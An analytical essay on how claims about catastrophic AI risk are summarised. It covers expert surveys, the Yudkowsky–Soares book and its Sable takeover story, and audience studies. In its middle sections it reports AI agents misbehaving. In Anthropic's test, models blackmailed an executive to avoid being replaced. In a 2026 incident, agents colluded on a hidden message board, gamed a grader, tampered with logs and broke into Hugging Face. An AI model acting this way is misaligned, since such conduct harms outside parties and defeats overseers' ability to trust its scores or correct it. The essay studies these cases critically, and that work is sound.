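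That is an extreme assumption, and AI Impacts has some evidence against it. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid people to take part, which should attract some who have no interest in the subject. About 10 percent of respondents said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median was still 5 percent. AI safety enthusiasts are probably more likely to reply, but that can't explain the median in this group.

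Critics also complained that the survey itself prompts people to think about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of this kind. It's hard to ask about extinction without mentioning it, and the difference between the first two rows of the table shows that wording matters. But in 2023 half the participants answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction.

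The next survey has made the old claim more accurate. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of 19,874 invited researchers replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median for the broader question had risen from 5 to 10 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. Harris had picked the wording with the highest answers, but two years later the figure no longer depended on that choice. It still refers to "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and it reflects the views of only the one in ten invited researchers who replied.

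### Means, medians and aeroplanes

In 2023 the broader question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Both are correct, and they differ because a few very worried people can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, for example, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2. The real answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) mentions, so neither figure describes a shared opinion.

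A writer can therefore make the risk sound three times as high by accurately quoting the survey's mean instead of its median. Writers also confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* calls the 5 percent the mean, which greatly understates the average estimate. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, that only 5 percent of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

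Harris and his co-authors turned the figure into an analogy by asking whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. Sundin replied that there was no plane yet, and that the question was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. His comparison is weaker now, because researchers have far more capable systems to examine than they did in 2023. But an aircraft engineer's estimate would come from test flights and crash records, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

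Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who revised the 2023 survey results for a journal in 2025, are more cautious than the people who quote them. They note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and shouldn't be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Some survey respondents may never have considered an argument like Carlsmith's, so the figure can't be used as a summary of their views on one.

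Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Carlsmith's argument requires this trait, so the result suggests that many respondents would have doubted part of his argument. Most respondents also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

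The survey does refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, uses it this way in the AI Impacts FAQ. For that purpose it hardly matters whether the median is 5 or 10 percent. The survey shows less about how much researchers worry from day to day, since someone can give a disaster a 10 percent chance and still spend more time worrying about something else. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

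A similar figure appeared in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who led the work on mesa-optimisers and now works at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body of the article, but the summary at the top attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which had about four years left. Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate, with a deadline and no mention of disempowerment, so it doesn't confirm the survey's 10 percent or follow from it.

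### The model that threatened blackmail

The best-known anecdote comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, a model worked as an email assistant at an invented firm and had instructions to promote American industry. It learned from the company's emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but they could send emails, and many sent him a threat.

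Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Other models had much lower rates. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had trouble understanding the original scenario. In an adapted version, o3 resorted to blackmail 9 percent of the time and o4-mini 1 percent.

These rates come from one carefully built situation, in which the model has a goal that conflicts with its employer's, is due to be replaced within hours, has a damaging secret about the person replacing it, and has almost no other way to stop him. Quoting the 96 percent without these conditions is like quoting Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment without its condition.

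Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm. They also noted that placing the important facts close together may have suggested to the models that they were supposed to use them, and that they knew of no case of a model behaving like this in real use.

To check whether the models were just playing along with an obvious piece of fiction, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model resorted to blackmail because it recognised a story, but it isn't conclusive, since what a model writes about its situation may not be what determines its behaviour.

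News articles gave more of the test's conditions than their headlines did. The BBC had reported an earlier version of the test, from the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under the headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. The headline gives only one condition, but the article explained that the model had to choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that when it had more options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the people in charge. TechCrunch's headline on the June study was *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, which turns a result about one scenario into a forecast. The article included the low rates for o3 and o4-mini and explained how few choices the models had. VentureBeat's headline kept the words "up to" before "96% blackmail rate against executives", but did not indicate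 that the executives were fictional.

The study supports the claim that models from several companies could choose a seriously harmful act that nobody had asked for, and that their safety training didn't reliably prevent it. One constructed case is enough to show that, but we can't use it to estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office. Someone who saw only these headlines might go further and expect an office assistant to blackmail its users if they try to switch to a competitor.

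### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, told a story at a conference in London. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack. The drone killed the operator. When its makers trained it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

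*Vice* ran the story as *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. In that story, the death happened only in a simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that there had been no simulation, only a "thought experiment". He added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because he considered the outcome plausible anyway.

As a thought experiment, Hamilton's story uses the same reasoning as Russell's coffee robot, with missiles added, and is exactly as strong. Nobody reports the coffee robot as news, because nobody thinks it exists. Readers who believed the simulation had taken place had an extra reason to expect such behaviour, and should have dropped that reason after the correction. But the correction is no reason to think the argument is wrong, so it gives sceptics little support.

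### Lessons from a chimp

The blackmail test did take place, but some researchers question how much we can learn from experiments like it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing a goal that developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

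A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, which her admirers took for a new compound word. She might just have been signing about the water and then the bird. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. The researchers had wanted the apes to talk and relied too much on striking anecdotes.

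Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming. They think researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. A model that produces a threatening email may be continuing a story in which a threat is the obvious next event. To call this self-preservation, a researcher would need a hypothesis that could fail and a comparison showing that the prospect of replacement caused the model to write the email. They don't conclude that the risk is imaginary, and they want the research to continue with better methods.

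Lynch and colleagues can answer part of this with a comparison they ran. The models refrained from blackmail when their goals didn't conflict with the company's and nobody was threatening to replace them with a model that had other goals. So the conflict and the threat mattered, and the secret alone wasn't enough. And in practice, if a company gives a model access to its email, the executive receives the same threat whether the model has a will to survive or is only completing a familiar plot.

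That reply supports the claim that such a model could do harm, but not the claim that it has lasting goals and is hiding them. The case for catastrophe depends more on the second claim, because a model that only acts out whatever story it is placed in wouldn't pursue one aim through months of different tasks. Popular accounts usually tell the anecdote as if it established both claims.

### A real break-in

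In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had designed this to demonstrate misbehaviour, so the complaint about contrived scenarios is much weaker here.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that could be used throughout the evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept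 it, and tried to tamper with logs.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat on it. o3 had the same habit of gaming the grader, but this attack was on a much larger scale and its victim was an outside company. It also looks like a modest form of instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access they hadn't been given because it would help with something else. Nothing in the finding suggests that they were trying to escape or to gain power over anyone for its own sake.

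Some of Summerfield's caution applies to the word "motive", because the investigators had to reconstruct the motive largely from what the agents wrote. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined had been faked. Still, the agents' actions suggest the same motive as their messages, because a cheat is useful only once the scorer accepts it.

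The Los Angeles Times reported that "a swarm of 700 AI agents" at OpenAI had broken into "a rival company to solve a problem". The number is right, but "rival" is misleading for a company that hosts other people's models. More importantly, the agents were trying to get credit for solving the problem they had been given without actually solving it. The newspaper used the incident to illustrate how AI programs "follow goals set by humans" but may do dangerous things on the way, which repeats the wishing lesson.

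A reader of that sentence would probably want developers to give their agents clearer limits. If they had read METR's finding, they would also want to know what in the agents' training had made a passing score worth so much effort, and whether developers can trust the scores of other agents that didn't get caught. Including the motive takes few words. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news story mostly about something else, reports in half a sentence that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it.

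The incident was still serious despite this finding. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one we get. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company, and a headline about machines trying to break free would have missed that a test score was enough to prompt the attack.

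## A whole book: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its online supplement

Even at 233 pages, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves a great deal out, as their institute, MIRI, had planned. In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI listed among its possible projects "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to omit. The book came out in September 2025, with an online supplement.

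MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It added in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human machines would be tragic, and that it wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely.

### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

Several people had told MIRI's communications manager that the institute should be more diplomatic, stick to ideas that politicians already took seriously, and not waste its credibility on sounding weird. The manager thought they meant well but rejected the advice. Plenty of other organisations were already being pragmatic, and MIRI believed that many of their staff agreed with it in private but softened the message in public. It also thought that audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, it thought a mild message would never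 get governments to do something as drastic as a worldwide halt. MIRI accepted that it might get fewer invitations in the short term because of its bluntness, and that it was probably making some mistakes.

In an interview with Greenberg (2025), *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares used Geoffrey Hinton as an example of the reticence he dislikes. Hinton tells world leaders that the chance of AI killing everyone is at least 10 percent. According to Soares, Hinton has also said that his own estimate is nearer 50 percent, and that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Soares compares this to the emperor's new clothes. The comparison may fit some people, but Hinton is a poor example, because learning that well-informed colleagues disagree is a good reason to become less sure.

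The blogger Scott Alexander gave the moderates' side in his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten. He put his own probability of catastrophe below 25 percent and guessed that MIRI's was around 95 to 99 percent. Moderates like him want to keep AI companies honest, study how AI systems come to have goals, and decide on stronger measures once the danger is clearer. They think a cautious tone helps them keep talking with academics, companies and governments. Alexander noticed that each side sincerely believes its own message and also thinks that message makes better publicity.

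People can be blunt without being certain, for example by saying "I think there's a one-in-five chance that this will kill my children". MIRI's reasons are good reasons for people to state their real opinion, whatever it is, but they don't justify leaving out the conditions attached to it. MIRI would presumably agree, since it wanted to hire writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments".

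### The title and the thesis

The title's only condition is that somebody builds superintelligence. In the full thesis, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the prediction to superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and the present understanding of AI. Soares kept both conditions when Greenberg asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all. He answered that building it soon, with "anything remotely like modern methods" and today's understanding, would be "a death sentence".

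The book's thesis supports the conclusion that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, but someone who has seen only the title will probably conclude that nobody should ever build one. Adler points out in a review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible. They think people could solve it by trial and error, like many other scientific problems, if people could survive the errors. Soares compares today's developers to alchemists in the year 1100. A modern nuclear reactor can turn lead into gold, but that was no reason to ask the alchemists for their best plan.

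The conditions make the prediction narrower but no less confident. They also exclude very little of what a company is likely to try in the next few years, because almost all of it would count as "anything remotely like" current techniques. A government deciding what to do about this year's projects would therefore draw much the same conclusion from the title as from the thesis.

The "if" compresses the argument fairly. It leaves open whether or when anyone will build such a machine, so the title doesn't depend on the first two of Carlsmith's premises, possibility and incentives. His 2021 estimates for the other four multiply to about 10 percent (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). He might have given higher figures for a full superintelligence, since the systems he had in mind could be less capable. Soares's estimates for the shorter version of Carlsmith's argument come to about 90 percent once such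 systems are possible. "Everyone dies" is therefore a fairly accurate summary of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, though the cover doesn't show how unusual their confidence is among people who worry about AI.

### Three claims in three layers

Much of the book's case rests on three claims that take up little or no space in the title and thesis.

| Claim | Title and thesis | Book | Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
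| A capable AI comes to want things | Assumed | The subject of chapter 3 | This "will tend to" happen, and wanting need not involve feelings |
| There is only one try | Assumed | Humanity gets one shot at "the real test" | Researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but not under the conditions that matter most |
| An AI could take over | Implied by "everyone dies" | Argued in chapter 6, then illustrated with a story | The story "isn't a prediction", but other paths lead to the same result |

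#### Coming to want things

The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting by behaviour. An AI wants something in this sense if it reliably steers towards a certain kind of outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs that can do "sufficiently impressive things" to tend to become like this.

*The Road to Wanting*, a longer page of the supplement, explains why. A driver who has memorised a list of turns needs a new list for every journey, while a driver who has learned the map can plan a route between any two places. A process that selects for success at many tasks therefore tends to favour planning, as in Hubinger and colleagues' calculation about habits and planners.

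Yudkowsky and Soares treat wanting as a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever without detecting the fault. A beaver whose twigs keep breaking can probably look for better ones, though the two writers admit they are speculating about beavers. Small improvements in planning are useful long before an animal reaches human intelligence, so evolution kept selecting for them.

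The digger wasp comes between the thermostat and the beaver. It leaves a dead cricket outside its burrow while it checks inside. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. The wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and Fabre could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, however, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three attempts. According to a note in the supplement, computer scientists used to pass around a version of the story based on an engineer's retelling, which left out the second colony. They used the wasp as an example of an animal that blindly follows a script, and the missing detail was evidence against that.

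This account of wanting is more believable than a bare statement that AI will have desires, but it supports less of the argument. A beaver steers towards a dry lodge, but it doesn't try to dam every river on Earth. For the book's conclusion to follow, the machine must also want something it can always get more of, and care too little about people to leave them any room.

Greenberg asked Soares why an AI wouldn't eventually decide that it had enough, as people often do. Soares answered that people who have had enough of their careers go on to want other things, such as time with their families, and that many would be more ambitious if they had more power. He also said developers could build a lazy AI, but it wouldn't be "the profitable sort". The argument therefore depends partly on what companies will choose to build, and readers lose this point if they remember only that intelligent machines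 come to want things.

#### Only one try

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier quotes the book's sentence "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thinks this claim depends on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go abruptly from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves more gradually, people should get several chances to catch dangerous systems and learn from them. She says the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that he didn't think his arguments depended on fast takeoff, but he did not persuade her.

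In the supplement's longer version of the claim, developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment has to hold once it is. Soares gave Greenberg the example of testing a candidate for dictator by putting them in charge of a small village for a week. People who trust the candidate and people who don't would both expect good behaviour in the village, so they would learn very little from the test about how the candidate would behave with control of the army.

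Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* explains his claim in much more detail. He means that the project as a whole gets one try, not that every step does. A new shoe company can redesign its shoes as often as it likes, but it gets only one chance to avoid running out of money. He denies that his claim requires a superintelligence to win instantly, makes every mistake fatal, or means people can learn nothing from earlier AIs.

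His main examples are space probes. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million and drew on the experience of earlier missions, but NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that a leaking valve had let fuel vapour build up over eleven months in zero gravity, which tests on Earth would not have reproduced. Viking 1 could receive new software by radio so that engineers could fix problems after landing. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the engineers never regained contact.

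In this form, the claim doesn't depend on fast takeoff, so Yudkowsky has a good answer to that part of Collier's criticism. But it is weaker than the book's argument requires. Viking 1 had been working on Mars for six years by the time of the faulty update. Having only one try makes a project harder, but how much harder depends on how well lessons from earlier systems carry over. Gradual progress would help them carry over, because the last system people could safely test would be more like the first one they couldn't.

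A commenter on the essay makes the same objection, that the disagreement is about how much carries over and Yudkowsky's argument can't settle that. Another commenter, on MIRI's separate essay *The Problem*, considered a case with three years of work on near-human systems before anyone has an obvious superintelligence. After analysing that case, the commenter thought AI takeover looked about a third as likely.

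Yudkowsky says that most AI safety specialists outside MIRI misinterpret the phrase "you only get one try", so he can no longer use it with them, but that congressional staff and national security professionals often understand it immediately. He thinks the specialists misread it because they have a position to protect. But specialists also know that the phrase can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others. A staffer who agrees at once may have understood Yudkowsky, or may have accepted a stronger claim than the one he is defending.

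#### Taking over

The book includes its own caveats here. In a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares offer only a "best guess" that a superintelligence would attack with technology we didn't know was possible, much as the Aztecs faced guns. Their "best wild guess" is that it would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". These phrases express doubt about the method and timing, but not about who would win. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6* has the heading "We'd Lose" and refers readers to the book for the main argument.

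Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* considers this the weakest step. The reviewer accepts that superhuman AI may arrive fairly soon and that nobody knows how to align it reliably, but doubts that it could gain enough power to kill everyone. The book's early chapters argue that some processes are too complex to predict "no matter how clever you are", with the peacock's tail as an example. The reviewer asks why a superintelligence could then design new forms of life so easily, since it would have to experiment, which takes time and equipment. The reviewer also points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win World War II, but Roosevelt and Churchill, who controlled the resources, stayed in charge.

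The objection about peacocks is only partly right. An engineer who can't predict how a river will change course can still build a bridge, and an AI could likewise choose designs whose behaviour it understood. The need for experiments is a better objection, because intelligence can reduce the number of experiments but can't always replace them. The reviewer also expects rival companies to have similar systems within months, so people could ask the second-best AI for help, much as a chess player could consult an engine.

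The book's middle chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable. Its developers run it on all their chips at once, using a new technique that makes it far more capable. It passes its wish to escape on to the consumer version, and copies of that version secretly work together to release a virus that gives people cancer. People hand over vast amounts of computing power in return for cures, until Sable no longer needs humans.

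Alexander objects to the new technique. Moderates expect many competing AIs to improve over several years, and the technique turns that scenario into MIRI's, in which one AI suddenly becomes dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, he wishes they had argued for it, since it is their main disagreement with everyone else. If they don't, he doesn't see why the story includes it.

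In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a longer book would have explored several scenarios. They warn that a story can be very unlikely even if each choice in it seems plausible, since ten choices that are each 80 percent likely give a story that is only 11 percent likely. They argue that the ending can still be predictable, because many paths lead to it. This is a reasonable answer to someone who merely finds Sable far-fetched, but it doesn't answer Alexander, who asks whether the paths without a sudden jump end the same way.

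### What reviewers found missing

Some complaints about the book stem from its brevity and could be resolved by reading the supplement. Transformer objected that the book doesn't compellingly explain why humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might suit us better. A commenter replied that nobody can address everything in 233 pages and linked to a page of the supplement about why AI wouldn't keep us around as we keep horses. The commenter added that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, so monkeys aren't a very comforting example.

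But the same review criticizes the book for spending five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl while leaving technical terms unexplained and using too little of the growing experimental evidence. Those pages could have gone to explanations or evidence, so the need for brevity only partly excuses the omissions.

Collier's criticism is similar but harsher. She disagrees with the old blog posts but thinks they make a consistent case, and she thinks the book doesn't. The book has whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want and very little on how one would come about. She also notes that the book cites the way companies now "grow" AIs through training as a reason to expect strange goals, although Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed programmers would write AIs by hand. Collier recommends that newcomers read the old posts instead. Her complaint is partly about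 compression, because she thinks the shorter version left out what held the argument together.

More pages would not have satisfied other reviewers. The reviewer for Lawfare, which covers law and national security, mentions the "extensive online resources" and still finds the thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares may not be able to settle these questions. Understanding AI also disputes the reasoning about takeover rather than the space given to it.

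Some readers were more favourable. Alexander thought the chapters on how goals go wrong were remarkably good and would recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction. Aric, a presenter for 80,000 Hours, based the video *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) on the book's scenario and included some of the main criticisms. He found the book compelling and ended up more worried than before.

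Most of these people already knew the debate. Collier says the book is for the "sane and happy majority" who don't know it, and that she can't begin to guess whether it will convince them.

### Does a caveat on a website count?

A caveat that appears only in the online supplement is evidence of what Yudkowsky and Soares think, but they haven't told it to someone who has read only the book. For example, the supplement discusses why humans keep horses, so a critic who says they never considered that question is wrong.

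Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the entire core argument and should "stand on its own". They didn't design the online supplement to be read from end to end, and its front page describes the extra material as background and details that "weren't essential to the book". This implies a fairly strict standard, that a caveat belongs on the website only if a reader could miss it and still draw the right conclusion.

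The digger wasp and the thermostat pass easily. So does the warning that Sable isn't a prediction, because, according to Alexander, the book has a similar warning. The caution about biological analogies is a harder case, since chapter 4 relies on one. Fast takeoff is harder still. Two sentences on it are not enough if Collier is right that the argument needs it. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the argument works without it, readers need to know how, because many of them will assume that "one shot" means a sudden jump.

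The supplement's front page and introduction give no figures on how many readers use it, and the book also influences people who never do. Alexander considers the possibility that a book is mainly an excuse for a media campaign that fixes "a paragraph or so of text" in the public mind. People who encounter the book that way are as unlikely to see a caveat in chapter 10 as one on the website. The thesis is more likely to reach them intact, because its two conditions fit into one spoken sentence.

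### Would a lower probability justify a halt?

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They also want a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI techniques, and a treaty that countries would enforce by bombing data centres as a last resort. Alexander reports that they would accept such strikes even against a state that threatened nuclear war in return. They expect the halt to last for decades.

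Soares thinks a far lower probability than his own would be enough. He told Greenberg that it was "insane" to build something with "a double-digit chance of killing every man, woman, and child". The book also has an argument from uncertainty, which Transformer quotes. In it, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung that is, so people who refuse to stop while they are uncertain will eventually reach it. This argument addresses uncertainty about where the fatal rung is, but it assumes that there is one, which someone with a 10 percent estimate doubts.

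Alexander sees a problem with arguments from low probabilities. People who warn about falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates can also say that it's hard to be more than 90 percent sure they are wrong, and that a 5 to 10 percent risk of disaster justifies changing everything. Most of us wait for better evidence. Waiting prevented some terrible policies against overpopulation, though millions of people were still forcibly sterilised, and it left many countries unprepared for COVID. He thinks a convincing book would have explained why AI should be an exception.

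The case for a halt depends on the alternatives as much as on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a halt has an even chance of holding and removing it. If no other safety measure works, attempting a halt lowers the risk from 10 percent to 5. If ordinary safety work would already have lowered it to 3 percent, attempting a halt as well lowers it to 1.5. A reduction of 1.5 percentage points is still a large benefit when everyone's life is at stake, but it is less than a third of the reduction in the first case. The drawbacks are the same in both cases, and include losing whatever good the delayed technology would have done and risking a war over enforcement. One critic who commented on MIRI's strategy put the risk below 20 percent and called a shutdown premature, partly because they thought AI would probably be very good for people alive today.

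So the demand for a halt depends more on the belief that nothing milder will work than on near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this because they think people get only one try and may get no adequate warning. Collier is therefore right that their policy can't be separated from their account of how AI will develop. Someone who put the danger as high as 50 percent, but expected gradual progress and useful warnings, might reasonably choose strict testing and a pause at the first serious failure.

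Different parts of the programme also need different levels of confidence. MIRI's more modest request is that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch" so that they could stop AI development if they later decided to. A risk of a few percent is enough to justify that, and probably enough to justify negotiating a treaty. Bombing a data centre in a country that threatens nuclear retaliation makes sense only if letting the project continue would be more dangerous than risking nuclear war, which requires a risk much closer to what the title claims.

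## What audiences conclude from short versions

Collier couldn't guess whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would convince people who were new to the subject. Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard University, collected some evidence at a public event about the book held there on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. Kestin had gathered counterarguments beforehand, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human goals.

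About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
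|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

Reporting the median can make the same results sound more dramatic. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, so a writer could correctly report, using the midpoints, that the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. That 20-point rise is three times the change in the mean, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

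### Why did newcomers move most?

Perhaps newcomers couldn't supply the caveats that a short talk leaves out. An expert who hears that power would be useful to an AI may remember that this doesn't show the AI would seize it, but a newcomer probably won't make that distinction without help. Kestin and Soares similarly suggest that the experts may have been better placed to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments.

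Or newcomers may have had more to learn. People who already know an argument have presumably taken it into account, so hearing it again shouldn't change their estimates much. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of learning. But someone who mistakes a short version for the whole argument would become more confident too. Confidence rose most among people with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. An hour's introduction could just as reasonably have made them less sure, since specialists disagree so much about the question.

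Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it, and people with no settled opinion may have felt it most.

The familiarity groups also have a weakness, because people rated their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whose mind was changed by the talk might have decided that they had known very little before. If so, people were in the "a little" group because they had changed their minds a lot, rather than changing their minds because they had known little.

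The survey can't separate these explanations. It had no control group, such as an audience that heard the same talk with more of the caveats, and no questions about which premises people had accepted. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The experts may also have differed less from everyone else than the table suggests. If each expert had the same 22 percent chance of moving up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still be about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten moved up.

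### Experiments with short texts

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study in which 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts. One text summarised expert opinion, one explained literal goals and instrumental convergence, one used an analogy about a young business person, and one told a story about humanity gradually losing control. After reading for an average of three minutes, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks.

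The story produced the largest average increase in concern and the text about goals the smallest, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance. Wilson also had no control group and didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand, so the 79 percent is the share of people who said the text had affected them. Twenty of the 100 respondents were friends and family.

The text about goals contains the step from "useful" to "will" that Thorstad and Gallow criticise. It states that if an AI designing a nuclear power plant learned that it would soon be turned off, the AI "would take actions to attempt to prevent this". No group read a version with "might", so the study can't show whether a more careful sentence would have worried readers less.

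Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured the opinions of 97 people in the United States before and after giving them excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic and other large-scale dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society. They also had less faith in safety testing, although this result is weaker because the questions about testing weren't the same before and after.

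It was unclear whether the articles made readers more worried about humans losing control of AI. Readers can apparently come to like AI less without becoming clearly more convinced of a claim that the argument for catastrophe depends on.

In their main experiment, with another 718 people, Hou and colleagues tested a common complaint about popular writing on AI, that it describes machines as if they were people. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across the texts on language models and on recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Years of reading such language might still have an effect, but popular authors should probably add the missing premises before they replace every "thinks".

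Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with news headlines in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others described its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not draw their attention away from those harms.

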